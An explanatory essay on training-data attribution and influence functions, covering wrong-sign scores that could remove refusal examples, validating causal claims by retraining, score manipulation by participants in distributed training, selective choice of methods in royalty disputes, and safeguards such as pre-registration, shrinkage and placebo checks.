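Someone who asks why a model gives harmful answers wants to know which documents made those answers more likely. Documents that made them much less likely are often about the same subject. For example, a conversation in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request resembles one in which it complies, and may strongly influence how the model responds to such requests. A developer who ranks documents by the absolute size of their scores, or gets the sign wrong, may delete the refusals and make the model more dangerous. The sign of a similarity score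 doesn't show whether a document made harmful answers more or less likely, because a text can closely resemble the harmful output while teaching the model to avoid it.

Attribution scores can have the wrong sign even when the formula is read correctly. The influence functions that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested on image generators often gave the wrong sign for the effect of removing training data, and a high linear datamodeling score doesn't rule out this error.

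Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI propose using influence functions to explain harmful and revisionist answers about political history. They mention a benchmark on which attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time for regions with little documentation. An answer could be wrong because the model absorbed state propaganda, because it learned from euphemistic news coverage, or because it had too little data and fabricated the answer. They argue that influence functions can distinguish these causes and that developers could then correct the data, a fix that should last longer than further training on human feedback. They give no measurements of whether this works.

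Showing that the model made something up would be hardest, because every ranking has a document at the top even when no document is responsible. An investigator who reads the ten top-ranked articles about a poorly documented region will probably find some with questionable wording. Deleting them would worsen the original problem, which was too little material about the region. To conclude that nothing in the data is responsible, the investigator needs to know how high the top scores usually are for answers with a known source and for answers without one.

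A developer can directly test whether suspected documents cause a behaviour by removing them, repeating the relevant part of training, and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. As a control, it can do the same after removing an equal number of similar documents at random. Without this test, a false negative is particularly dangerous because the developer may believe it has removed the cause and stop looking.

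### What happens when people act on the scores

Using the scores can change the quantity they measure. Cleaning a dataset does this directly, because removing some examples can change the influence of those that remain. For example, deleting one of two duplicates may make the other's leave-one-out effect large. Scores calculated before a deletion don't describe the dataset after it, so a developer who deletes in several rounds has to recalculate them between rounds.

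Payment gives contributors a reason to change the data they submit. The *Standards* describes how testing a few school subjects can lead teachers to neglect the others. A songwriter who knows that a method favours long recordings can submit longer ones. If the society pays by leave-one-out effect, a rival could reduce a songwriter's score by submitting a close copy of the song, because the model would no longer depend on the original. The society may have validated the method on music that people wrote without thinking about attribution, and that evidence becomes weaker as more songwriters take attribution into account.

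Contributors can also manipulate scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied training in which several participants, such as hospitals, keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. The server combines the updates and scores each participant's contribution. They found that a single participant could substantially raise its own score by adding a small amount of artificial data to its local training. The shared model remained as accurate, and defences that look for abnormal updates didn't detect the change. Most honest participants' shares fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect appeared across several datasets, models and scoring methods.

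The scores in that study measure how much a participant improves the model in general, not its influence on one output. It is also debatable how much of the manipulator's extra credit was undeserved. Gao and colleagues explain that these scores add up small improvements over many rounds of training, so the artificial data may have helped a little at each step. But the final model was no more accurate, so the manipulator would have received more money at the honest participants' expense without making the model better. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning.

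The uses Gao and colleagues have in mind are partly hypothetical. They suggest that a group of hospitals might divide reimbursement by contribution, or that a data marketplace might admit and remove suppliers based on their scores. In such a marketplace, a manipulator could get an honest competitor expelled as well as underpaid.

### Choosing the method that favours a claim

Someone who can choose the attribution method can favor their own side without tampering with the data. If a publisher and a developer disagree about a text that appears twice in the training data, each could use a respectable definition of influence and report an accurate figure. The developer could report a leave-one-out effect of zero, while the publisher could report the effect of adding the text to an empty training set, which might account for the model's whole answer.

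Random error gives each side more room to choose a favorable score. Suppose a work's true influence is 1, and ten methods or settings give scores with independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten will average about 1.77 and the lowest about 0.23. A claimant who reports only the highest and a defendant who reports only the lowest will differ by a factor of nearly eight, without either fabricating a score. Real methods share some of their errors, which narrows the range, but they also differ in targets and biases, which widens it. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods, so an advocate would have many scores to choose from.

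Ownership of the method can create the same conflict of interest. According to Music Business Worldwide, STIM's licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", and STIM's preferred provider is Sureel. On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group announced that it had agreed to buy Sureel (*Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*, Music Business Worldwide). If Warner's songs and those of independent writers compete for the same pool, one of the competitors will own the tool that divides it. There is no sign that either company has adjusted a score, and a music company has good reasons to want attribution to work. But small choices about settings could shift a lot of money even if everyone acts honestly, and outsiders would find those choices hard to check. Warner says the technology breaks each work into component parts and traces how AI models use them. That description could fit a measure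 of resemblance as easily as a measure of influence.

### Safeguards

Naming the method in advance removes most of the freedom to choose a favourable result. The parties would have to fix the definition of influence, the software version, the damping, the checkpoint and the treatment of negative scores and duplicates before anyone sees a score for the works in dispute. Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. Naming a method in advance doesn't make it accurate, and a party that knows how a method generally behaves can still propose one that suits it. For example, a publisher of long books could benefit from proposing a method that adds up scores over words. The parties should therefore test the method on works that belong to neither of them.

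Reporting uncertainty would prevent many of the errors in the payment example, especially if the uncertainty affects the payments. Psychometricians have long used a formula, due to Truman Kelley, that pulls each score towards the average according to its reliability:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reliability} \times \text{score} + (1 - \text{reliability}) \times \text{average score}$$

In the payment example the reliability is zero, so everyone correctly receives an equal share. With a reliability of 0.5, a contributor who scores 2 when the average is 1 would receive payment for a score of 1.5. The adjustment reduces the average error, but it underpays the few contributors whose influence really was exceptional, and they could reasonably object. It corrects only random error, so a stable bias towards long recordings would remain.

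The *Standards* asks anyone who claims that coaching doesn't affect a test to document how much scores change with coaching. The equivalent for attribution would be to pay a team to try to inflate its own scores before the system goes into use, and to publish how much they rose. Gao and colleagues call for scoring rules that are incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by contributing honestly.

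Having a second party verify the scores is the hardest safeguard to arrange, because the verifier needs the training data. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI note that most models with downloadable weights come without their training data, so outsiders can't run influence functions on them. A licence or a court could require access to the data. Repeating the original calculation would then expose tampering and mistakes in the code, but it would reproduce any bias in the method. The verifier could look for bias by retraining a smaller model without a random sample of the works and comparing the results with the scores.

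A royalty society could more easily run the placebo check with untrained documents. It could commission some new songs, keep them out of the training data and submit them for scoring along with the licensed works. Comparing what the new songs would have earned with the payments for similar licensed songs would show roughly how much of the money depends on a song having been in the training data.
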